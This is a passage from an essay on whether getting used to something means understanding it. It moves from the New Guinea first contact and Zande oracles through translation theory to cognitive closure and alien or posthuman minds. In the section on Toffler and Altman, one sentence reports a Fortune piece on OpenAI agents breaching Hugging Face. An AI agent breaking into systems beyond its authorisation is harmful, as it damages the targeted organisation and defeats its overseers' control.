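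Newer research focuses more on why the same move is harder for some people than for others. Geeraert, Demes and Ward (2021) examined how travellers' well-being relates to the gap between what they expected and what they found in *Sojourner expectations*, and Genoni and colleagues (2026) studied cultural distance among recent German migrants in *Is It All About the Costs*. *The Longitudinal Examination of Associations Among Coping Styles* cites several studies of the return home, in which students often felt stressed, disoriented and alienated in their own countries. This is rather like Stratton stepping up too soon at his own stairs after he took off the lenses, and it suggests that living abroad had changed what these students expected of people.

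### The highlanders and the Leahys

Exchange students know a good deal about their destination before they leave, and they have usually met foreigners. But when outsiders reached the highlands of New Guinea in the 1930s, neither they nor the highlanders had known that the other existed. The Australian film-makers Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson later interviewed people from both sides for their film *First Contact* (1983) and a book of the same name (1987).

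In 1930, maps left more than half of the Australian territory of New Guinea blank. Willis (1969) reports in *An Epic Journey* that people generally imagined the interior as jungle and mountain, home to a few small groups of ferocious headhunters. The gold prospector Michael Leahy and his brothers thought they were entering uninhabited country, according to Australian Screen's *First Contact*. They found wide valleys full of gardens, which by later estimates fed a million people.

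The highlanders had similar gaps in their knowledge. Seashells from the coast may have been reaching the Goroka Valley for 9,000 years, passing from neighbour to neighbour. But mindstalk (2016) notes in *First Contact*, a blog post about the book, that the highlanders had never heard of the white people who had been living on the coast for fifty years.

Leahy and his partner Michael Dwyer walked into the Goroka Valley in November 1930 with a line of carriers from the coast. A man called Gelepet-amelaho, who saw them on the 6th, later told the historian Peter Munster that his people had never seen skin like theirs and decided the visitors had probably come from the sky. The next day, he and his clansmen led the visitors to the boundary of their land and called out to their neighbours to welcome the spirits. Munster (1986) explains in *A History of Contact and Change in the Goroka Valley* that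 many people in the valley believed their ancestors came from the east, where the sun rises. The strangers came from the east too, so they could easily be ancestors returning from the dead.

This belief let people make sense of the visitors very quickly. Some thought they recognised a dead father, brother or son among them. The belief was wrong, but it was the kind of general knowledge that theory-theory describes, except that it was about spirits.

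The highlanders also used their own customs to interpret strangers. Extracts from *Points Unknown* on the website book excerptise quote a man called Gasowe, who explained that his people wore only enough to cover their private parts. When they saw men covered from head to foot, they concluded each must have an enormous penis wrapped round his waist. This conclusion follows if people cover only what they have to hide, and old stories about men with giant penises supported it.

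Then they began to check whether the strangers ate, drank, slept and defecated. Some doubted the last because the men's trousers seemed to have no opening for it. The strangers used a latrine behind a screen, so one man hid nearby and watched. Kirupano Eza'e, another highlander, recalled what people said after inspecting the place: "Their skin might be different, but their shit smells bad like ours."

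Other discoveries also suggested that the white men were human. In the film, women who had slept with them recall realising that they were only men. But some evidence was misleading. When Dwyer took out his false teeth to disperse a crowd, everybody ran.

The highlanders began dealing with the strangers before deciding what the strangers were. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Reckoning* reports that they traded sweet potatoes, pigs and women for steel axes and for shells, which were cheap on the coast and precious inland. mindstalk concludes that they took some time to decide whether the whites were human, but quickly worked out how to benefit from them and how dangerous they were.

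Misreading the other side's intentions could be fatal, so both sides had good reason to learn them quickly. The highlanders, who had no rifles, were in much greater danger. When the expedition met a new group, Michael Leahy would shoot a pig to show what a rifle could do. According to Fiske, two of Leahy's armed guards, Toa and Tupia, recalled in *First Contact* that he told them not to shoot anyone unless a spear or an arrow hit one of their own party, and then to shoot to kill. The expeditions killed and wounded highlanders who attacked them or tried to steal their goods.

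Long acquaintance did not affect all the newcomers the same way, either. One of Michael Leahy's brothers married two local women and never left. Michael also spent decades in New Guinea, but at the end of his life he railed against its independence.

Most of what we know about the highlanders' first thoughts comes from people who were children or teenagers in the 1930s and told their stories fifty years later. By then they found their mistakes funny, and retelling may have embellished the anecdotes. Munster, who interviewed many such witnesses, warns that elders often tell a life story as a performance, sometimes with themselves as the hero. He checked their accounts against patrol reports and diaries where he could. *Early Contact as Drama and Manipulation in the Southern Highlands (2009)* adds that outsiders have long found romance in stories of explorers mistaken for spirits. The general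 outline is still credible because several highlanders remembered it separately.

By 1949 the people of the Goroka Valley were starting to grow crops for cash. Munster was visiting schools in the valley on the day of the Moon landing in 1969 and found teachers and pupils crowded round the radio. Many of them had grandparents who had watched Leahy arrive.

### Chickens and granaries

Strangers' bodies give many clues about them, but their beliefs may stay puzzling even after years of friendly contact. The beliefs of the Azande of central Africa are a famous example. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande in the late 1920s and published *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* in 1937.

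A Zande man who wanted to know whether his wife had been unfaithful could consult the poison oracle. An operator gave poison to a chicken and asked it to die if the answer was yes. He then gave poison to a second chicken and reversed the question, so that this one had to live if the first answer was right. If both died, the two answers contradicted each other. The Azande could explain this by saying that the poison was the wrong kind, somebody had broken a taboo, or a witch had interfered.

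They explained events by witchcraft as well as by ordinary causes. When an old granary fell on the people sitting in its shade, everyone knew that termites had eaten through the supports. They used witchcraft to explain why it fell while those people were under it. Europeans would call the timing a coincidence and seek no further explanation.

Evans-Pritchard came to understand all this well enough to live by it. He ran his household with the help of oracles and found this as satisfactory as any other way he knew. He sometimes caught himself blaming his own misfortunes on witches. But he still thought the Azande were mistaken, because there are no witches and the poison cannot reveal adultery. In his view, their thinking was logical but, unlike science, did not agree with reality.

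The philosopher Peter Winch objected to that last step in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964). He argued that we cannot compare a whole way of thinking with reality from outside, because what counts as real depends on how people use the words "real" and "unreal" in their own lives. Evans-Pritchard had also noticed a contradiction. The Azande thought that witchcraft passed from father to son and from mother to daughter, so if one man was proven to be a witch, every man in his clan should be one too, yet they did not draw this conclusion. Winch replied that the Azande had no interest in a general theory of witchcraft, and that a European who pushes their ideas to a contradiction has misunderstood them. He suggested that Zande magic was less like bad engineering than like a prayer in which someone accepts that the harvest does not depend only on her.

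Winch is right that someone who sees the oracle only as a faulty lie detector has missed much of what it did for people. But the Azande also used it to find out whether a journey would be dangerous, and they would have cared if its answers had nothing to do with what happened. They could be wrong to trust its predictions and still make sense to outsiders. Winch thought that people can understand foreign ways of life because birth, death and sex matter in all of them. This gives some hope of understanding other humans, but less of understanding minds that have none of the three.

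### Learning a language and translating it

Winch's argument depends on what words mean to the people who use them, so the next question is how an outsider can learn those meanings. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who meets a people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit". To check, he works out which sounds mean yes and no, then points at other rabbits and asks "Gavagai?" Quine called this radical translation, because the linguist has no dictionary, interpreter or related language to help him.

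The man would give the same answers whether "gavagai" meant "rabbit", "a connected set of rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit", however many rabbits the linguist pointed at. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but only after translating "same", and a different guess about that word could offset a different guess about "gavagai". Quine concluded that several translation manuals might fit everything the speakers would ever say and still disagree with each other, with no fact to determine which is right. Most linguists would write "rabbit" because they assume that other people pick out the same sort of whole, moving, edible things that they do.

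People can get by with imperfect translations. In the Goroka Valley, Australian patrol officers mapped Gahuku-speaking areas using interpreters who spoke Bena. A clan called Ha'na'zuha became Faniufa, though Gahuku has no "f". Munster reports that the clan came to answer to either name and that the local school's noticeboard has the wrong one.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that Quine had confused translating a language with learning it. Kuhn had argued that scientists on either side of a revolution may use terms that have no equivalents on the other side. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. No single modern word can replace "phlogiston" wherever they used it, partly because its meaning depends on other terms, such as "principle" and "element", that they also used differently from us. But a historian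 can read their books until she uses all these words correctly and can predict what one of the chemists would have said about a candle in a jar, and she can then teach her students to do the same.

His everyday example was the French word *doux*, which describes honey, bland soup, a gentle slope and a tender memory. English has no single word for all of these uses, only several that each cover some of them. A student learns *doux* as French children do, by hearing it used.

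Kuhn's distinction between translating a language and learning it helps the adaptation argument. We could learn the concepts of a foreign or alien language even if we couldn't translate them into the ones we started with. But Kuhn's historian and the chemists she studied had all seen candles burn and had learned a first language as infants, and humans and aliens might not share such experiences.

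### Could a language be wholly untranslatable?

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that every language must be at least partly translatable into ours. If he is right, any alien who speaks is at least partly comprehensible. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), he rejected the shortcut of refusing to call anything a language unless we can translate it. He thought the conclusion was correct but needed an argument, and he offered one.

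1. People who speak different languages may still share their concepts if the languages translate into each other. A mind with wholly alien concepts would therefore have to speak a language that we could not translate at all.
2. To treat someone's noises as speech is to credit her with many precise beliefs and intentions.
3. We cannot credit her with beliefs that precise unless we can translate what she says.
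4. To recognise an untranslatable language, we would therefore need some other sign that it was one. The usual suggestions are that it organises the world or our experience, or that it fits them.
5. A language can organise the world only by sorting the things in it. If we can tell which things it sorts, we can already translate part of it.
6. A language fits the world, or fits all possible experience of it, if what its speakers believe is largely true. A wholly alien language would then be one that was largely true but untranslatable.
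7. We have no grasp of what it is for a sentence in another language to be true apart from translating it.
8. So we can make no sense of a language that is wholly untranslatable.

Davidson illustrates the fifth step with a wardrobe. Someone can organise the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled if asked to organise the wardrobe itself instead.

The seventh step depends on work by the logician Alfred Tarski. According to Tarski, a theory of truth for German should imply, for example, that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of that statement translates the German sentence. Davidson thinks that if we could not translate German, we would have nothing to put there.

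Davidson also argues that translators have to assume a lot of agreement. Suppose you and a friend watch a ketch sail past, and he admires the handsome yawl. (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast is further back on a yawl.) Either he has mistaken the boat or he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second is more likely. You can tell only because you assume he is right about most things, such as that there is a boat. With a complete stranger, you don't know what she means or what she believes, and you can't work out one without the other. Davidson thinks the only way to begin is to suppose that she mostly believes what you would in her place, which philosophers call the principle of charity.

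One objection is that small differences could add up. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can make nothing of Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. They might tell us so, but then we would wonder whether we had understood their language correctly. This is a good reply if our only evidence is the noises Plutonians make. It is weaker if we repeatedly see Saturnians talk to Plutonians, say where there is ice, and then find it there.

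Real undeciphered scripts also test the third premise. Scholars are confident that Linear A, which people in Crete wrote over 3,400 years ago, records a language, although nobody can translate it. Their confidence comes from the parts they do understand. They can read the numbers, and one word regularly appears before a sum, so it probably means "total". They have less evidence about the Indus script, and some researchers have argued that its signs are not writing. Both cases fit Davidson's view fairly well, although they concern scripts that nobody can translate yet rather than ones that nobody ever could.

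His conclusion is also limited. He allows that parts of a language may resist translation, and thinks we can make sense of this as long as we can translate the rest. He also denies having shown that all speakers share one set of concepts, because if we cannot make sense of the claim that their concepts differ, we cannot make sense of the claim that they are the same.

### The nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel replies to Davidson's argument that the idea of something we could never conceive makes no sense. He asks us to imagine people who never get beyond a mental age of nine. They talk and know a good deal about the world, but none of them will ever understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If no one more intelligent existed, a philosopher among them could make Davidson's argument about what they can conceive. He would be wrong, and we know what he is missing.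 Nagel thinks we may be in the same position, whether or not anyone knows what we are missing.

Nagel argues against the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. He considers this a form of idealism because it makes the extent of reality depend on our minds. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* states the view more exactly: necessarily, if a thing exists, someone who counts as one of us could conceive that it exists. T. R. Edward points out that Nagel never defines "us". The nine-year-olds do not count, and neither would people far more intelligent than Nagel. The view would be much easier to believe if "us" included anyone who might one day descend from us, and easier still if it included Vinge's enhanced humans.

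Kuhn's historian could get from modern chemistry to phlogiston by reading one book after another, but the nine-year-olds have no such route to Gödel. In *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos*, Thomas describes Nagel as a radical realist who thinks future theories of the world may be beyond our present understanding. To follow them, we would have to work through every stage in between, and Nagel doubts we could. The dispute over cognitive closure is about whether human minds have a permanent limit of this kind.

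Nagel's example is a stronger objection to that view than to what Davidson set out to prove. If an ordinary adult turned up among the nine-year-olds, they would easily recognise that she was speaking a language. They could translate her requests for water, her complaints about the rain and her questions about where to sleep. They would get stuck only when she talked about Gödel's theorem. That is a partial failure of translation, which Davidson accepts.

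However, he says in parentheses that he will neglect possible asymmetries, and the asymmetry matters here. The adult can translate everything the nine-year-olds say, but they can translate only part of what she says. If an alien were to us as the adult is to the children, we might chat with it about water and sleep and never find out how much of what it said we were missing.

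## Does getting used to something amount to understanding it?

Nagel's nine-year-olds could live happily with the adult for years and never follow what she said about Gödel. Most of us are similarly used to ordinary objects we don't understand. People use a flush toilet several times a day, and few could explain why the bowl empties.

This is a problem for the second premise of the adaptation argument, that people can come to understand what they adjust to. How serious it is depends on how much someone must know about a thing to count as understanding it.

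### From putting up with it to redesigning it

Suppose the flush frightens a two-year-old. Over the next thirty years, she might go through five stages:

1. **Tolerating it.** The noise no longer makes her cry.
2. **Using it.** She presses the handle when she has finished.
3. **Predicting it.** She knows that it won't flush properly again for a minute, and that half a roll of paper will block it.
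4. **Explaining it.** In a common design, the handle releases the water in the cistern into the bowl all at once. The water rises over a bend in the pipe behind the bowl and fills it. As it falls down the far side, it pulls the rest of the water after it, until air gets in and breaks the siphon. Meanwhile, a float in the cistern has dropped and opened a valve, which lets in fresh water until the float rises again and shuts it.
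5. **Repairing or redesigning it.** She can work out why the cistern never stops filling, or build one that needs half the water.

People can skip a stage. A plumber's apprentice may learn to replace the valve without knowing what a siphon is, and a physics teacher may be able to explain the siphon but not do the repair. But each stage usually takes some knowledge that the previous one doesn't.

People often stop adapting to a thing once they can use it, because they can cope and have little reason to learn more. The woman in the prism glasses stopped improving once she could pick up the cup, and she hadn't learned any optics. Similarly, the owner of a working toilet makes no mistakes that would teach her how it works, and she calls a plumber when it breaks.

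A defender of the premise could reply that it says only that people *can* come to understand what they adjust to. Most adults who use a toilet could indeed learn about siphons in ten minutes, but they could do so because of abilities they would have had anyway, and their years of using one contribute very little. A dog that drinks from the bowl has also stopped minding the noise, put the toilet to use and perhaps learned when the fresh water comes, yet it can't be taught about siphons.

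### What a butterfly knows about people

Some animals know even less about humans than a dog does and still cope with them. Hal Finney, whose post opens the selection by Finney and colleagues, used these animals to examine the idea that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects. Insects understand nothing about human society, so by analogy we would understand nothing about posthumans.

Finney objected that insects probably don't understand anything, including flowers, so the comparison is weak evidence about creatures that do. To make it fairer, he replaced understanding with a model of the world, which insects do have. Even if a butterfly is an unthinking robot, evolution has built into it a model that lets it find flowers and avoid predators. We can then ask whether that model covers humans in as much detail as it covers everything else.

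Finney thought insects' models of people work reasonably well. A butterfly avoids people because they are large animals, and this helps it, since some of them are trying to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived in human company. He concluded that we might likewise get some simple things right about how posthumans would behave, although their mental life could be far beyond anything we can imagine.

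A butterfly can get out of a person's way despite the huge gap in intelligence between them, and people who think posthumans would be unpredictable have to explain why. But the example gives little support to people who expect to understand posthumans, because the butterfly manages a crude form of prediction with no understanding at all.

Insect adaptation also suggests that getting used to something doesn't require understanding it. In the 1980s, pest controllers began killing cockroaches with sweetened poison, and within about a decade some populations avoided glucose. The cockroaches that liked sugar had died and the rest had bred, without any of them working out what the bait was for.

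Finney also chose insects that have survived. Swarms of the Rocky Mountain locust once covered large parts of the American plains, but the species died out around 1900, probably because settlers had ploughed and irrigated the valleys where it bred. Avoiding large animals did not protect the locusts from that. A crude model of a stronger party is enough only while that party does nothing important that the model leaves out.

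### Things no single person understands

In the same discussion, Damien Sullivan thought that people already lived among the products of superhuman minds. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. Language, writing, money and contracts link people into firms, and a firm can make things too complicated for any of its members to grasp. The chief executive is only human, but she bases her decisions on far more work than one person could do. Sullivan concluded that, in terms of superhuman accomplishments, the Singularity had already happened.

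He gave another example a few days later. Engineers use existing chips to lay out and simulate new ones, and he doubted that they could design the new ones in two years otherwise. A person might not have the attention span to keep track of a whole processor, even with plenty of paper, which he considered an important cognitive enhancement.

People have adapted to the 747 well enough to fall asleep on it. Whether humans understand it depends on whether a group's understanding counts, as Boudry and colleagues think it does for the Higgs boson. Boeing built the plane for more than fifty years and redesigned it several times, which would be hard to do if nobody understood it. Keil (2010) argues in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that science also depends on shared understanding. Individuals' explanations are coarse and full of gaps, and they succeed by drawing on what others understand.

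It seems right to credit Boeing with understanding the plane, but only because people can find the knowledge if they look for it. A passenger who asks why the wings bend can go to a structural engineer, who may send her to a metallurgist, and eventually she will reach someone who can answer and whose colleagues can check the answer. Now suppose an airline bought a sealed engine from extraterrestrials and ran it for fifty years without an accident. No one she asked could explain how the engine worked, but passengers would be just as calm as they are on a Boeing, so their calm isn't evidence that anyone understands the plane.

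Sullivan's examples therefore support the adaptation argument less than they first seem to. They show that people can be comfortable with things no one person fully understands. But humans designed every part of the 747 and explained the parts to one another in human languages, so the plane was never beyond human understanding in the way an alien engine might be.

Sullivan also thought that people in poorer countries often understood the products of richer ones but couldn't make them, because production depended on widespread trust, reliable contracts and large organisations. This bears on the last stage of the scale, because somebody who can't build a thing may still understand it.

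### Why people think they can explain a zip

People are poor judges of which stage they have reached. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. After rating all 48 items, they wrote step-by-step explanations of four, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They then rated their understanding again.

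People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

The result for procedures is the most useful one here, because using something requires knowing a procedure. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports that adults judge their knowledge of procedures much more accurately than their understanding of how devices work. It also found the illusion about devices in older children. A man who says he can use a toilet is nearly always right, but if he says he knows how it works, he may be overestimating his understanding.

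Adaptation may even contribute to the illusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact. English makes this confusion easier because "How does this work?" can refer to either. Someone who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. People may also mistake what they could easily look up for what they know, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that this will get worse as search engines and AI make answers easier to find.

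It is less clear what the drop in ratings measures. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three experiments in which people who tried to explain one thing, such as a zip, then gave lower ratings to their knowledge of something unrelated, such as how snow forms. Struggling to explain a zip does not reveal any particular gap in what a person knows about snow. The attempt may have taught people how much a proper explanation requires, which would mean their first ratings were too high, or it may have lowered their confidence, so that some of their second ratings may have been too low. I suspect both happen, but people lose much less confidence after describing how to cook pasta, presumably because they find they can do it.

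People who can't explain how a zip works may still know something about it. Keil (2003) argues in *Folkscience* that people have skeletal frameworks of expectations, which they fill in when they need to, and some ability to tell which experts to rely on. A woman who knows that her toilet depends on falling water and that an electrician would be no use understands it in outline. That is enough for some purposes, though she would be wrong to think she understood it in detail.

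### Knowing that the Earth moves

People can also understand something and still find it unnatural. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked 65 students to judge 200 short statements true or false as quickly as they could. Science agrees with the theories people form as children on half of the statements, such as that the Moon revolves around the Earth, and disagrees on the other half, such as that the Earth revolves around the Sun.

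The students made more mistakes on statements that conflicted with childhood theories in all ten subjects, and were significantly slower in eight. With fractions, they judged 90 per cent of the consistent statements correctly and 74 per cent of the conflicting ones, taking an average of 3.5 and 4.1 seconds. To accept that 1/13 is greater than 1/30, a student has to ignore that 30 is greater than 13. In a larger study of 150 students, which the psychologists published in 2012, the students took almost half a second longer, on average, over the conflicting statements, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*.

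Shtulman and Valcarcel conclude that learning the science suppresses the earlier theory without erasing it. But the students may have learned the counterintuitive science less well. In the 2011 study, they got only 47 per cent of the conflicting statements about evolution right, which is no better than guessing, so many had probably never learned the theory. The answer key is also debatable in places, such as where it marks "Fire is composed of matter" as false. A flame consists largely of hot gas, and a student who knew this might hesitate for a good reason.

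Two other findings support the view that the old theories survive. In the 2012 study, as Scientific American points out, the students who knew the most science were especially slow on the conflicting statements. If poor learning were the only problem, we would expect them to be quick. Young children often deny that plants are alive because plants don't move about, and in an experiment by other researchers, even biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals as living things.

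In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) tried to remove the delay by teaching. They gave 138 students a tutorial that explained the relevant science and refuted common misconceptions about it. Afterwards the students judged counterintuitive statements more accurately, but no faster. In a separate experiment with 100 students, showing scientific diagrams between the statements, rather than photographs of everyday scenes, also improved accuracy but not speed.

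Shtulman and Young also point out a weakness in the evidence about professors. A biologist who studies reactions inside cells may think about whether plants are alive no more often than anyone else does. Nobody in these experiments had spent years practising the exact judgements that the test required, and a single tutorial provides far less practice than that. The delay might shrink much further in someone with those years of practice.

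The experiments on zips and on fractions both support Vlerick and Boudry's view of the feeling of understanding. People overrated their understanding of zips, which were familiar, but they were slow over the counterintuitive fractions even when they got them right. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may also overrate their understanding.

The highlanders who thought they recognised a dead brother in Leahy's party believed within a day that they understood the strangers. They were right about the danger but wrong about nearly everything else. We could make the same mistake with an alien mind that reminded us of someone. We might also have an excellent theory of an alien mind for centuries, use it to make correct predictions, and still need an extra half-second to believe them.

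### Clock riots and future shock

The same question arises for whole societies, which sometimes have to absorb a lot of new technology at once. *Why the Singularity won't be as big a deal as you might think*, an extract from Arbesman's 2012 book *The Half-Life of Facts*, bases its case for calm on two historical examples. Chris Magee and Tessaleno Devezas had studied the growth of Portugal's empire in the fifteenth century and the improvement of clocks over the last thousand years. Both developed exponentially and ended in what people might call a singularity. Portugal came to control a maritime empire that nearly circled the globe, and clocks came to measure time far more finely than anyone can perceive.

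Magee and Devezas found that people had absorbed these changes without major disruption, often within a generation in a given community. They noted that nobody mentions any "clock riots". Arbesman takes this as a sign that humans are very adaptable, though he accepts that one brain can hold only so much. He suggests that people deal with this limit partly by reorganising what they know. An international list of causes of death had about 150 categories in 1893, while the classification of diseases released in 1990 had 12,420 codes.

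Two examples are not many, and it is easy to find others that went differently. English textile workers smashed machines from 1811 onwards, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in 1830. The Portuguese example also depends on whose experience counts. The people of Malacca, which a Portuguese fleet captured in 1511, might have considered the empire's growth a major disruption. And townspeople who did not riot over a new clock had shown that they could tolerate it and probably that they could use it, but very few could have explained what kept it regular.

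Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, writes in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything". He says that after some initial shock, most people are already used to AI, and that they soon go from being amazed that it can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. He argues that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", so what sounds overwhelming now will probably feel manageable to those who live through it.

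Altman's evidence is mostly that people found new kinds of work after the industrial revolution, and that the years from 2020 to 2025 felt less strange than a description of them would have sounded beforehand. The second point fits what psychologists have found about how people forecast their feelings, but it concerns feelings rather than understanding. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi replies that people have got used to AI mostly by finding ways to ignore it. That is the first stage of the scale, and a person can reach it without paying attention to AI. Altman also has a company to promote, though this doesn't make him wrong. A July report in Fortune (2026) returned to his essay and also covered a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. Years of asking chatbots for recipes would not have prepared many people to foresee that breach.

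The American writer Alvin Toffler had argued almost the opposite in his 1970 book *Future Shock*. He thought that people who face too much change in too short a time become confused, apathetic or ill. He compared this condition to culture shock but considered it worse because, unlike unhappy travellers, people cannot go home to a society that no longer exists.

Some of Toffler's evidence came from soldiers who collapsed under the strain of battle and from survivors of disasters. He also relied on a scale that Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe had published in 1967, which scores events by how much adjustment they demand. The death of a spouse scores 100, getting married 50 and Christmas 12. Rahe and his colleagues used this approach with more than 2,500 American sailors, and those whose lives had changed most before a voyage tended to fall ill more often at sea. But the correlation was only about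 0.12, so a sailor's score would hardly have helped to predict whether he would fall ill.

The scale also consists mostly of events that could have happened in any century, such as bereavement and marriage, so a link between them and illness is weak evidence that technology is making people ill. Later evidence undercuts the comparison with culture shock too, since few exchange students turned out to go through the crisis Oberg described.

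Toffler may still be right that there is a limit to how fast things can change before people stop coping, since none of the more reassuring evidence tests it. Clocks improved over centuries, and even the changes of 2020 to 2025 left most people with the same homes, jobs and relatives. Toffler and Altman mainly disagree about where that limit is, and settling their disagreement would not tell us how much people understand.

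### When coping is evidence of understanding

Sometimes a person copes in a way that would be very hard to explain unless she understood. Suppose two lodgers are equally used to the toilet in their house when the water company cuts off the supply. The first presses the handle and gives up when the cistern fails to refill. The second fetches a bucket of rainwater and tips it into the bowl all at once. She has never done this before, but she reasons that a sudden rush will fill the bend and start the siphon, while the same water poured slowly would just trickle over it.

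So adaptation is evidence of understanding when the person can handle cases that she has not practised and that her old habits would get wrong. The evidence is stronger if she can also explain why her method works to someone who can check the explanation. Her confidence adds little to this evidence, as the experiments on zips showed, and hesitation does not weaken it much. The same applies to a group, except that different members may supply different parts of the answer.

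This test applies to people as well as to plumbing. If the exchange student who has learned when to laugh at Turkish jokes makes up one of her own and her hosts laugh, she has probably understood something about what they find funny. The Englishwoman in Tehran failed the test with the scarf. But if the aunt had been too polite to look hurt, the Englishwoman could have lived there comfortably for years without realizing that she was insulting people who gave her presents.

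## Is anything beyond human understanding in principle?

The Englishwoman in Tehran could have stopped insulting people who gave her presents if a friend had told her what she was doing. Someone could correct most everyday failures of understanding in the same way. But if human minds are cognitively closed to some truths, nobody could explain those truths to us. The strong conclusion of the adaptation argument would then be false, and an alien might know some of these truths.

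Philosophers who defend closure are often called mysterians, though they need not believe in anything supernatural. Colin McGinn, the best known of them, considers the mysteries ordinary parts of nature. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, he says that a thing can exist even if nobody can know about it, and that whether it is intelligible depends on the mind trying to understand it.

### The case for closure

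Chomsky's distinction between problems and mysteries grew out of his work on language. Children learn grammar from fewer examples than they seem to need, so he concluded that they are born knowing a good deal about what a human language can be like. This knowledge helps a child learn Welsh or Tamil, but it would hinder her in learning a Martian language that worked on other principles.

Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, explains that Chomsky credits people with a "science-forming faculty", meaning whatever parts of the mind they use in scientific inquiry. Chomsky thinks this faculty has limits, like any biological system, so some true theories are probably beyond it. He calls questions within those limits "problems" and questions beyond them "mysteries". The mechanism of heredity was a problem, since biologists solved it by discovering the structure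 of DNA. Chomsky doesn't claim to know exactly which of today's unsolved questions are mysteries.

His comparison with language leaves open the possibility of understanding through study. A child who could not pick up Martian might still study it at university, writing down its rules and looking them up when needed. She would never speak it like a native, but she could translate it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for closure more directly:

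1. The human mind has a built-in structure. (A brick has none, which is why it never learns anything.)
2. A mind with a built-in structure can form only certain kinds of belief.
3. A mind that can form only certain kinds of belief will miss some important truths.
4. So the human mind will miss some important truths.

Fodor also held that people are born with all their simplest concepts, including the concept of a proton, and can form others only by combining these. He saw no guarantee that the simplest concepts include the ones a true science would need. Few philosophers accept this view of concepts, and Vlerick doubts that Aristotle was born with the concepts needed to form the concept of a computer. But the four steps do not depend on Fodor's view of concepts.

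McGinn argues from other animals:

1. Other animals are closed to some truths. Dogs, for example, will never understand electrons.
2. Humans are animals too, with brains that evolved to do some things and not others.
3. So humans are probably closed to some truths as well.

Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, thinks McGinn's argument needs only to make closure plausible. He compares it to the philosopher Thomas Reid's suggestion that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they get light from the Sun and some have moons. Such arguments depend on whether the likeness is relevant. Enjoying a book with a green cover, for example, is no reason to buy another green book. In McGinn's argument, the likeness is that evolution produced both human and animal minds.

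McGinn also thinks humans will never understand how the brain produces consciousness, although he believes some ordinary property of the brain is responsible. In an undergraduate thesis, *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, Bevandić (2017) explains why McGinn thinks we cannot find that property. Introspection reveals nothing about brain tissue. Examining the brain reveals only things in space, such as cells and currents, and we can explain what they do without mentioning consciousness. McGinn sees no other route, but he allows that a different kind of mind might find the answer easily.

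Bevandić replies that people may lack the right concepts only for now, and that work on some other problem could supply them, as has happened in mathematics. In about 1637, Pierre de Fermat claimed that no cube is the sum of two smaller cubes, and that the same is true of every higher power. Mathematicians failed to prove this for over three centuries. Andrew Wiles succeeded in 1994 by proving part of a conjecture about curves that other people had proposed for different reasons. Anyone who surveyed the possible approaches in 1900 would have missed this one, although one such success does not show that consciousness will be explained in the same way.

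### Understanding a question without its answer

Dennett and the philosopher Uriah Kriegel object that humans differ from other animals in a way that ruins McGinn's comparison. Kriegel says that rats don't understand trigonometry but aren't troubled by trigonometric problems either, whereas people do worry about consciousness. He argues that anyone who understands a question must also understand its possible answers. If you ask how much John weighs, you may not know the answer, but you know that "150 pounds" would be one and "yes" would not. So if we understand the problem of consciousness, we can understand what would solve it. If we can't, we haven't properly understood the problem and shouldn't declare it insoluble.

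Dennett makes a similar point with an imaginary library of every possible book. One of these books must be the best explanation of free will in fewer than 500 pages of short English sentences, and another must be the best explanation of consciousness. If we can understand all the sentences, he asks, couldn't we understand the books?

The library certainly contains a best book of that length, but the best may not be any good, as with the best one-page guide to brain surgery. A real solution might need far more than 500 pages, or use terms that would take another thousand volumes to define. A reader can also understand every sentence without understanding the whole book, like the customer with the ten-million-clause phone contract.

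Kriegel's principle works well for questions about which of several things is true, but less well for questions about why something is true. A ten-year-old who can multiply understands what Fermat claimed and what it would mean for him to be right or wrong. But she could not follow Wiles's proof, nor could most professional mathematicians without years of study. She knows that a proof would explain why Fermat was right, but knowing this doesn't help her understand the proof. How the brain produces consciousness is the same sort of question, so we could understand the question without being able to follow the answer.

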